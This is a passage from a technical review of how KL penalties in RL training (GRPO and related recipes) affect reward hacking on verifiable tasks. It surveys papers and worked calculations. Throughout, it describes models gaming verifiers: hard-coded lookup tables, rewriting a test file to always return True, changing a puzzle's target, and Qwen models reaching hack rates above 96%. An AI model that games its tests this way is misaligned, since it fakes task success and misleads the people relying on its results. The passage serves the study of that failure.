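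NVIDIA's test complicates the discovery hypothesis. Without a KL penalty, GRPO soon settled on a narrow set of outputs, while a small penalty kept its outputs more varied. A policy that has collapsed onto one method will find few exploits. A KL penalty mostly preserves the reference policy's variety, which may not include very rare exploits but does include the common ones. Clip-Higher also slowed the collapse, by favoring unlikely tokens. How a recipe keeps its outputs varied may therefore matter more for discovery than whether it has a KL penalty.

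### Reward hacking in these reports

None of these comparisons measured a hack rate. They tracked accuracy, response length, entropy and KL divergence, usually on mathematics. Experiments that vary β on tasks with known exploits are much better evidence of how the penalty affects reward hacking.

NVIDIA says the penalty reduces overfitting to spurious reward signals, which is close to the older argument for it, but didn't test this separately. Hu and colleagues rely on the reward instead of the penalty. They gave 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else, with no bonus for format, and argue that this minimal design leaves no room for reward hacking. That claim is too strong because a policy can still guess, although they reduced the scope for guessing by leaving out multiple-choice questions, which DeepSeek had kept.

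*Magistral* describes how Mistral ran each program in its coding tasks on 20 tests chosen at random from those available, using the same 20 for every response in a group. If a problem has many more than 20 tests, a lookup table that passes one set will probably fail the next. Mistral also corrected tests whose expected output disagreed with the consensus of many solutions. These measures target the exploit directly, whereas a KL penalty would discourage it only for being improbable under the reference model.

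The Skywork report describes one episode as a form of reward hacking. The first stage of training limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 40% of responses initially exceeded the limit. Because these were cut off before giving an answer, the verifier scored them zero. The researchers worried that this punished sound reasoning for being long, so in one variant they left the cut-off responses out of the calculation.

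In that variant, accuracy among finished responses rose, as intended, but the share of cut-off responses rose too and overall accuracy fell. An unfinished response no longer counted against the policy, but a wrong answer still did. The policy apparently learned to run past the length limit on problems it would otherwise have got wrong. When the team went back to counting cut-off responses as failures, their share dropped sharply.

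All of these runs had a KL coefficient of zero, so they don't show whether a penalty would have helped. But the reference policy produced cut-off responses 40% of the time before training, and a penalty for leaving that policy does little to discourage what it already does often. DAPO's overlong filtering is a similar change, yet it raised accuracy by six points. The danger seems to depend on exactly how a recipe excludes cut-off responses.

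### Why the same coefficient can restrain differently

Recipes cannot be reliably ranked by β. Two recipes with the same β can restrain the policy by very different amounts, because training follows the gradient of the penalty, not its value.

For each sampled token, GRPO computes $r - \log r - 1$, where $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If the samples come from the current policy, the average of this quantity is exactly the KL divergence. Its gradient, however, is that of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows. As in the earlier example, the reversed divergence is almost the same for a rare exploit as for a very rare one.

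The difference shows up in the weight with which each version pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response:

$$\text{KL divergence: } \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO's term: } 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The first grows without limit as a response becomes less likely under the reference policy, while the second never exceeds 1. The table is for a policy that now exploits its verifier in 50% of responses, assuming, as before, that nothing else about it has changed. It shows how strongly each gradient pushes down the log-odds of exploiting, before multiplication by β.

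| Exploit rate of the reference policy | KL divergence | GRPO's term |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| One in a million | 3.45 | 0.50 |

A true KL penalty would resist the rarer exploit three times as strongly as the more common one. GRPO's original term resists both about equally, and resists the rarer one only a seventh as strongly as a true KL penalty would. There is therefore little reason to expect GRPO's original term to restrain rare exploits more than common ones, although the reinforcement hypothesis predicts that a penalty should.

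The limit of 1 also means the penalty is weak at the usual coefficients. When one response in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO pushes up the probability of every token in it with a weight of 3.9. At β = 0.001, the penalty pushes back on the unusual tokens with a weight of at most 0.001. The penalty becomes the main force only once nearly every response in the group succeeds, because the advantages then shrink toward zero.

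GRPO's term no longer averages to the KL divergence when samples come from an older version of the policy, as they do whenever the system takes several gradient steps on one set of samples. The weight can also become very large in the other direction. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the current policy has reduced it to 0.01%, the penalty pushes the token back up with a weight of about 5,000 when it appears among the older samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy gradients, worse samples in later rounds and unstable training to such updates.

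DeepSeek corrected both problems by multiplying the term by the ratio between the current policy and the one that produced the samples:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

The correction matters even when the two policies are identical and the ratio is 1, because the ratio still depends on the parameters and so contributes to the gradient. Including this contribution gives the gradient of the true KL divergence. A coefficient of 0.001 would therefore have a different effect in DeepSeek-V3.2's formula than in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

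Correcting the KL term matters more as training systems become less synchronized. *Magistral* and *GLM-5* (2026) describe asynchronous systems, in which the policy can change while responses are still being generated. Mistral's system has no KL term, but anyone adding one to such a system would need to allow for the delay between generating a response and training on it.

The penalty's strength also depends on where a recipe applies it. Lambert describes putting the penalty inside the reward as standard in training from human feedback. There, the penalty goes through the same normalization as the reward, so in a group whose rewards are nearly equal, dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify the penalty. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, where its weight stays constant.

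### Stability with and without the penalty

The clearest case of collapse without a penalty is still the visual-spatial training in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, where a KL coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. That penalty measured distance from a frozen reference policy. DeepSeek-V3.2's recipe has a separate safeguard that ignores unsuccessful responses if the current policy has moved too far from the recent policy that produced them. DeepSeek found that this helped in some otherwise unstable runs. Such a safeguard can prevent sudden failures without limiting how far the policy eventually moves.

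Too strong a KL penalty can also destabilize training. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.04 and 0.001 in a small experiment. With 0.04, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. With 0.001, response length was much steadier, and scores were slightly higher on three of the four measures. The very large weights in GRPO's original KL term might be responsible, since a larger coefficient amplifies them, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

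A small KL penalty also doesn't guarantee readable text. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B, one of the ten base models, ended up writing gibberish in a mixture of languages despite a coefficient of 0.0001. NVIDIA's model, trained with the same coefficient, went through a period of repeating its answers and failing to stop, until the team penalized responses that didn't end properly.

Stability is thus a reason to keep a small penalty in some settings, but the models trained without one show that the penalty isn't generally necessary. Stability is also a different goal from preventing reward hacking, because a policy can learn an exploit while reward rises steadily and the training curves show no sign of trouble.

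### A penalty that depends on the domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* treats the strength of the KL penalty as a setting to choose for each kind of task. DeepSeek found that some domains, such as mathematics, did better with a weak penalty or none. In the same run, it also trained the model on coding-agent tasks, using rule-based rewards, and on general questions, where a language model scored each response against a list of criteria.

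This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to limit reward hacking, because the penalty would be weakest where the verifier is hardest to fool and strongest where a learned judge might score unfamiliar text wrongly. However, DeepSeek chose the strengths for performance, and the report doesn't mention reward hacking as a reason. Coding fits the arrangement less well, since its rule-based rewards would suggest a weak penalty, but test suites accept many incorrect programs.

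The training recipes behind most of the leading closed models are unknown. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues complained that the reports on existing reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, hid the key parts of their training. DeepSeek has since published R1's settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers of closed models that were pulling ahead of open ones. The developers of closed models may use a strong KL penalty, a weak one or none, so a report of an exploit in one of their models doesn't by itself show that a missing penalty caused it.

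## A small model computed exactly: how the penalty changes the odds of an exploit

If training always reached the best possible policy for its KL coefficient β, the hack rate on a prompt would depend on only three numbers: β, the reference policy's probability of a correct answer, and its probability of an exploit. Real training doesn't always reach that policy, but the calculation shows what a KL penalty can do in principle and how large β would have to be to do it.

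### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

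The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Let $Z$ be their sum. Dividing by it gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy reweighted by reward, as in the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty.

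Now let the reward be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 if not. Relative to the rejected responses, every accepted response becomes more probable by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Between two accepted responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If the reference policy writes a correct program 200 times as often as a lookup table, so does the best policy, whatever the value of β. In effect, training filters out the rejected responses without changing the proportions of the accepted ones. The penalty therefore can't favor correct answers over exploits any more than the reference policy did.

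### An easy prompt and a hard one

On an easy prompt, let the reference policy answer correctly 20% of the time and produce an exploit 0.1% of the time. On a hard prompt, let it answer correctly 0.01% of the time and produce an exploit 1% of the time. The best policies are then as follows:

| KL coefficient | Easy: correct | Easy: exploit | Hard: correct | Hard: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |
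| 1 | 40% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.04 and below | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

In every row, exploits make up 0.5% of accepted responses on the easy prompt and 99% on the hard one. A policy that starts out much more likely to solve a problem than to cheat on it stays that way, but when it can hardly ever solve the problem, most accepted responses are exploits, even if exploits are fairly rare to begin with.

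A strong penalty lowers the hack rate on the hard prompt, but it also lowers the rate of correct answers by the same factor. This is much like the early stopping that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.

An average over the two prompts can also mislead. Across both, exploits make up 5% of the reference policy's accepted responses. With a small β they make up 50%, although the mix of exploits and correct answers on each prompt hasn't changed. The average rises because the hard prompt, which contributed few accepted responses before training, now contributes half of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) warn about this effect in *Wrong the Same Way* and average the per-prompt shares of exploits instead. A rising overall hack rate therefore doesn't by itself show that training favored exploits over correct answers, or that the policy drifted toward unusual ones.

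### The price of a rare exploit

The penalty has more to offer when no correct answer is within reach and the choice is between an exploit and failure. If the reference policy produces the exploit with probability $p$, the best policy produces it with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The exploit rate passes 50% when β falls below about $1/\ln(1/p)$. For an exploit with a probability $p$ of one in a million, this threshold is $1/\ln(10^6)\approx 0.07$. The rate rises abruptly around it, from 2% at β = 0.1 to 62% at β = 0.07 and over 99.99% at β = 0.04.

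Comparing the penalty with the reward gives the same threshold. A policy that always uses the exploit earns a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of $\ln(10^6)\approx 13.8$ nats from the reference policy, so the penalty exceeds the reward only if 13.8β is more than 1.

Common settings are far below this. At *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04, the penalty would deter only exploits rarer than about one in 72 billion. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 0.001, the limit is one in $10^{434}$. These limits apply to the combined probability of all the responses that use the exploit. A particular response of 10,000 tokens can easily be as improbable as one in $10^{434}$ even when the exploit itself is much more likely.

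Two details of real recipes raise the required coefficient further:

- **Reference resets.** Because resets can divide the effective coefficient by the number of windows, deterring the one-in-a-million exploit over DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 windows could take a coefficient of about 1.9.
- **GRPO's original KL term.** Its gradient is that of the reversed divergence. The same calculation, with rewards left unnormalized, then gives an exploit rate of about $1-\beta$, however rare the exploit was. Even β = 0.1 would leave it at 90%. (The odds between accepted responses still don't change.)

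The same β also produces different acceptance rates in different models. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) inverts the formula to find the β that gives a chosen acceptance rate. For 90% acceptance, β should be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the acceptance rate directly because it is much easier to interpret. Every common coefficient corresponds to almost complete acceptance on any prompt where the base model has a realistic chance of success.

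### Why the heavy-tail result doesn't carry over

A well-known theoretical objection to the KL penalty applies to rewards with no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a learned reward equal to true usefulness plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base model, but are no more useful than it is.

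Such a policy very occasionally produces an extremely overrated response. For example, suppose a response has a reward of 10,000 and the reference policy produces it once in 10 million attempts. Raising that rate to once in 10,000 adds 1 to the average reward and about 0.0006 nats to the KL divergence.

This can't happen with a reward of 0 or 1, because the same change in behavior would add only 0.0001 to the average reward. To raise the average reward by 0.5, the policy has to change at least half of its responses, and the KL divergence has to grow accordingly. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. The rewards from two open reward models they examined also looked mostly light-tailed, so the problem may be uncommon even in training from human feedback.

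They also prove a reassuring theorem, but it doesn't apply to verified tasks either. If usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy ever more useful. Correctness on a verified task has an upper limit of 1, and a verifier's exploits do harm by becoming common rather than by earning extreme rewards. On the hard prompt above, a weak penalty produces 99% exploits.

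### How rare exploits are for a model that imitates people

All these penalties depend on how often the reference policy produces the exploit. The case for the penalty assumes that a model trained on human text will rarely do what people rarely do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption can fail in unfamiliar situations, even for an ideal imitator.

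The argument is roughly as follows:

1. An ideal imitator weighs every hypothesis about how people behave that fits its data, and it gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
2. One such hypothesis is that people behave as usual until some new kind of event happens, and then start maximizing the reward.
3. No data can rule this out before the event. If the event and the reward are both simple to describe, the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than the truth, so it keeps some weight.
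4. A policy that maximizes reward after the event therefore has a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit doesn't depend on how safely people would really act, or on how long the policy goes on acting.

More training data helps little. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left increases extremely slowly.

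They also ran an experiment with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. A policy trained with PPO wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. The reward was another model's score for how positive the sentiment of the student's replies was. Instead of a penalty, the policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each time, and the empty turns left room for many more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy could only partly do this, although it used almost all of the 10 nats. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred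 the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

A policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can do something in every conversation that the base model does in only one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the policy's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the base model, which imitates them.

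The KL penalty for a lookup table might become small in the same way. Returning 55 for an input of 10 is an unusual line in a Fibonacci function, but once a program contains one hard-coded result, another is much less surprising.

The theorem and experiment are a good reason not to infer the KL penalty on an exploit from how rarely people would write it. They are weaker evidence about how large that penalty is, because the theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody could run, and the experiment covered one task with a learned reward. Sampling a base model many times and counting its exploits would be a far more direct test.

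Cohen and colleagues chose a budget because they couldn't find a suitable fixed penalty. Weaker penalties became negligible once the policy found a high-reward strategy, while penalties strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. The abrupt threshold in the formula would produce this behavior.

One proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks for help when too little probability is left. A KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people it imitates. No one yet knows how to build a practical version.

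### Whether training would find the exploit

The formula assumes that training compares every possible response. In practice, training can reward an exploit only after it appears in a sample, and whether it appears depends on the number of samples rather than on β.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses. If an exploit works on every prompt and has a probability of one in a million per response, about five of those responses would contain it even if the policy never drifted. The chance of seeing it at least once is 99.5%, compared with about 0.5% for an exploit with a probability of one in a billion. If an exploit works on only one prompt in a hundred, the expected number of successes is a hundred times smaller.

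Five successes may not be enough for the model to learn an exploit, since they would be scattered over thousands of training steps and later updates could undo their effect. But a large run could discover a one-in-a-million exploit even without drift.

Drift matters most for exploits with a probability between about one in 5 million and one in 72 billion under the base model. A run of this size would probably not sample them from the base model, but if the policy drifted to them, even a coefficient of 0.04 would make the penalty too small to stop it from keeping them. The penalty could still help by preventing that drift. But it would do little if the partial exploits leading to them were already fairly common in the base model, because the penalty on those would be small.

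### Many best policies at β = 0

As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. Dymetman shows that this is the closest policy to the reference among all those that produce only accepted responses. At exactly β = 0, however, all of those policies are equally good because each earns an average reward of 1, whether it always answers correctly, always uses the same exploit or mixes the two.

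In principle, then, even a tiny penalty makes a difference, but only a small one to the objective. On the easy prompt, a policy that always exploits is 5.3 nats further from the reference than the best policy, so at β = 0.001 the best policy scores only 0.005 higher on the objective.

Such a weak preference may not persist in a real network. Dymetman points out that a language model can easily learn to repeat one accepted response but may be unable to keep all accepted responses in their original proportions. As β shrinks, a small gain in acceptance outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors policies that concentrate on a few responses.

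In a toy model, responses are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if the first and last digits match. The policy can't fully represent this rule because it chooses the last digit based only on the middle one. At β = 0.1, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the sequence 000, whereas the ideal policy would put about 49% on the six accepted sequences whose digits aren't all the same. Dymetman presents this concentration as a tendency rather than a guarantee. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that training will settle on a correct answer, and it may settle on an exploit if that is easier to repeat reliably.

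Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, while fine-tuning on fixed examples can end up much further away (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025, *RL's Razor*). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, and attributes this to the use of the model's own samples rather than the KL penalty.

But this tendency does little to prevent exploits that the model can already find. Among the policies that the verifier always accepts, the one closest to the base model on the hard prompt uses the exploit 99% of the time.

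### Why gradient training changes the odds

Gradient training doesn't keep the odds between accepted responses fixed, even on one prompt. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a simple example with three outcomes (correct, exploit and rejected) and one adjustable parameter for each. With no penalty and very small steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{correct}}}=(1-p_{\text{accept}})\,(p_{\text{exploit}}-p_{\text{correct}}).$$

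Whichever is more common, correct answers or exploits, makes up a growing share of accepted responses, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. By the time the verifier accepts 99% of responses, exploits on the easy prompt have fallen from 0.5% of accepted responses to about 0.025%, and correct answers on the hard prompt have fallen from 1% to about 0.01%.

In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on others, including prompts where it is wrong and the verifier rejects it.

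### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues studied this sharing in a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. The prompts were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer, which was the exploit.

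The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from a different one for each prompt to a single one that worked on all 64. The number of errors in the verifier stayed the same.

The base model was trained on examples in which a small share of the answers were exploits. It answered correctly 44% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between prompts. The main measure was the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted responses that are exploits, averaged over prompts. The base model's hack fraction was 0.128, and pure filtering would leave it unchanged.

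They then trained without a KL penalty for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per condition. When each exploit worked on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy rose to 97%. When one exploit worked on every prompt, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy was 84%. The 0.160 average isn't clear evidence of an increase over 0.128, because the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was 0.11. The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is much stronger.

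Li and colleagues tested whether sharing weights between prompts was the cause by giving each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting weights. With separate copies, the hack fraction hardly depended on how many prompts had the same exploit. Even when one exploit worked on every prompt, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 96%.

The mechanism follows from how training compares responses. Let $V$ be the policy's pass rate, and suppose it is the same on all prompts. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, the answer does better than average by $1-V$, so training makes it more likely. Where the verifier rejects it, it does worse than average by $V$, so training makes it less likely. If $u$ is the share of the wrong answer's total probability that falls on prompts that accept it, the net push is proportional to

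$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

At a pass rate of 50%, training reinforces a wrong answer that works in 75% of the cases where the policy tries it, and suppresses one that works in 25%. As the pass rate rises, the exploit has to work more widely to keep growing. (The full version also weights each prompt by how strongly an update there affects the others.)

This is only part of what happens in the model, and other effects were about as large. The prediction had the right direction 70% of the time for individual prompts and 93% of the time when averaged over the prompts in each condition.

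The learning rate mattered as much as the exploit. The table shows the change in the hack fraction from the base model:

| Learning rate | Each exploit works on one prompt | One exploit works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

With the shared exploit, the average reward was at least 0.997 at all four learning rates, so nobody could have told from the reward which runs had learned to exploit the verifier. The main results use a learning rate of 0.001 because it was the smallest that came close to the best reward. Sampled GRPO, with groups of eight responses, gave a similar contrast, with the hack fraction falling by 0.103 in one condition and rising by 0.663 in the other.

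So whether exploits grow without a penalty depends heavily on which prompts they work on and how fast the policy learns. This affects which verifier flaws are worth fixing first. In a further test, Li and colleagues started with a base model that had learned both kinds of exploit, and compared removing the shared one with removing all the single-prompt ones. Both fixes correct the same number of errors, but removing the shared exploit left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points more accurate at 0.003.

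The experiment provides little evidence about how models discover exploits, because the researchers planted the exploits in the base model. They also counted an exploit as shared between tasks only if its text was identical. Lookup tables for different programming tasks contain different text but use the same trick, and a language model may well learn the general trick. If so, a lookup table behaves more like an exploit that works on every task.

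### Adding a penalty to the multiplication model

Li and colleagues also trained with six KL coefficients, using the exact KL divergence from the frozen base model. The penalty pulled the hack fraction back toward the base model's value, as the formula predicts.

With single-prompt exploits, this was harmful. Without a penalty, training had reduced the hack fraction by 0.104. At β = 0.3 that reduction disappeared, and accuracy was 82% instead of 98%. Some of the lost accuracy is probably unrelated to exploits, because at β = 0.3 even the best policy often fails on hard prompts, as the earlier table shows.

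The same pull toward the base model should be useful when an exploit works everywhere, especially at a learning rate of 0.003, where training without a penalty increased the hack fraction by 0.6. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of accepted responses is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. The penalty coefficient was also 0.3, which is 300 times DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

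### The penalty limits the amount of change, not its direction

Moya and colleagues derive a guarantee that doesn't require training to reach the best policy. If the policy starts at a fixed reference and follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the penalized objective never falls. The total penalty therefore can't exceed the reward gained. With $p_0$ as the initial acceptance rate,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta},\qquad |\text{change in hack rate}|\le\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{2}}.$$

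At common coefficients, the guarantee places no real limit on the hack rate. With an initial acceptance rate of 20% and β = 0.04, it allows a KL divergence of up to 20 nats. The resulting bound on the change in the hack rate is more than 300 percentage points, though the rate can't change by more than 100. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points would require a β of at least 40. The true change may be far smaller than the bound.

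More importantly, Moya and colleagues argue that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. They consider two tasks with the same prompts, verifier and reference policy, but with the labels swapped, so that the correct answers in one task are the exploits in the other. Training runs identically on both, so any change that replaces exploits with correct answers in the first task does the reverse in the second. Therefore, whatever the value of β, no method that uses only the verifier, the policy and the reference policy can be guaranteed to reduce exploits without reducing correct answers.

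This rules out a guarantee for all tasks, but the penalty can still work on a particular one. Real tasks aren't symmetrical in this way, since a base model trained on human text is presumably more likely to write a correct Fibonacci function than a lookup table. The penalty relies on that tendency, so its benefit is limited by the share of the reference policy's accepted responses that are correct solutions rather than exploits.

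An experiment with a small language model shows how far training can move a model from that mix. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% exploits and 40% failures. If the model reproduced those proportions, about half of the responses the verifier accepted would be correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model may have learned to copy the hint because copying is much easier than applying the rules.

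They then added a correction based on audits, which check whether accepted responses are really correct. The correction makes the exploits found in the audits less likely, and is designed to avoid slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of the test responses were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited only a quarter.

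## Countdown-Code: three penalty strengths and a test file the model can edit

If the calculations for small models carry over to real language models, a KL penalty of ordinary strength should hardly affect an exploit that the reference policy already produces fairly often. Researchers at MIT trained a model with three KL coefficients on a task that allows such an exploit because the model can rewrite its own test.

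### The task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases its task on a number game. The player combines a few given integers to reach a target, using each exactly once. For example, 2, 29 and 54 can make 56 as 54 / 2 + 29.

In Countdown-Code, the model receives the puzzle as two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` contains a function that checks the expression. The model reasons in writing and then returns both files, and the verifier runs the returned solution against the returned test.

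The model can easily cheat by replacing the check with a function that always returns `True`, or by changing the target in `solution.py` to a number it has reached. The prompt tells the model to put its solution in `solution.py`, but it doesn't explicitly forbid changes to `test.py` and even asks for edited versions of both files.

The task is useful for research because a separate program can check every expression against the original puzzle. A response that passes the returned test but fails this check is an exploit, so nobody has to judge the model's intent.

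### A few exploits in the fine-tuning data

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with GRPO, without fine-tuning them beforehand. Only two learned to exploit the verifier, even though each run sampled about 160,000 responses. The other six got better at the puzzles instead.

The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it occasionally rewrote the test. The team used a common filtering method, keeping every solution that passed the test o4-mini returned with it, so about 190 exploits (1.2%) stayed in the data.

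After fine-tuning, the models still produced almost no exploits, but some began to hack within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. In further tests on small models, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of exploits in the fine-tuning data by leaving out honest solutions. At 5%, these models reliably learned to hack too.

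The fine-tuning data also seems to have determined which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's exploits, rewrote the test in nearly every hacked response. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, did so about 60% of the time, always by changing the target rather than the test. In one response, it failed to reach 57, gave an expression equal to 175, and entered 175 as the target.

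Six models didn't learn a one-line exploit through reinforcement learning alone, but fewer than 200 examples were enough to seed it in several of them. This is evidence against drift as the main source of these exploits. However, Khalifa and colleagues don't list a KL coefficient among their training settings, so we can't tell from their runs whether a penalty would have changed anything.

Training on Countdown-Code also changed how models solved ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the team showed each model up to three tests and hid the rest. Another language model then judged which solutions exploited the visible tests. After reinforcement learning, about 40% of Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests were judged to exploit them. One was a lookup table that returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else. A model can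 evidently learn a general strategy of satisfying the tests, not just a specific piece of text that works.

### Training with three KL coefficients

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the same task to compare KL coefficients in *Right in the Right Way*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on o4-mini's solutions, this time with 10% exploits. They then ran GRPO on 15,000 puzzles with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, using the fine-tuned model as the reference. They used each batch of samples for only one update, so clipping had no effect and the KL penalty was the only explicit restraint.

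All three runs ended with a hack rate above 96%. Damani and colleagues define the hack rate as the average reward from the returned test minus the average reward from the original test. The model therefore solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles, down from about 20% before reinforcement learning.

Adding back a KL penalty of the strength that reasoning recipes use would therefore not have prevented reward hacking here. But this result comes from one small model that was unusually susceptible to hacking. Khalifa and colleagues had found that it hacks even without fine-tuning, and here one in ten of its fine-tuning examples demonstrated an exploit.

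### Tokens, whole responses and the price of the exploit

Damani and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because it acts on tokens, while the properties that matter belong to whole responses. They argue that a hacked response can reuse many of the fine-tuned model's tokens and local patterns, so its KL divergence stays low.

A simpler explanation is that the exploit was already common. If the reference policy rewrites the test 10% of the time, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence from it of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, compared with a reward of 1. The fine-tuned model may have hacked at a lower rate than the share of hacks in its training examples, since Damani and colleagues report little hacking at that stage. But even at a rate of one in a thousand, the penalty would be only 0.07.

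The distinction between tokens and whole responses matters less than it seems. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out, the divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences for its tokens:

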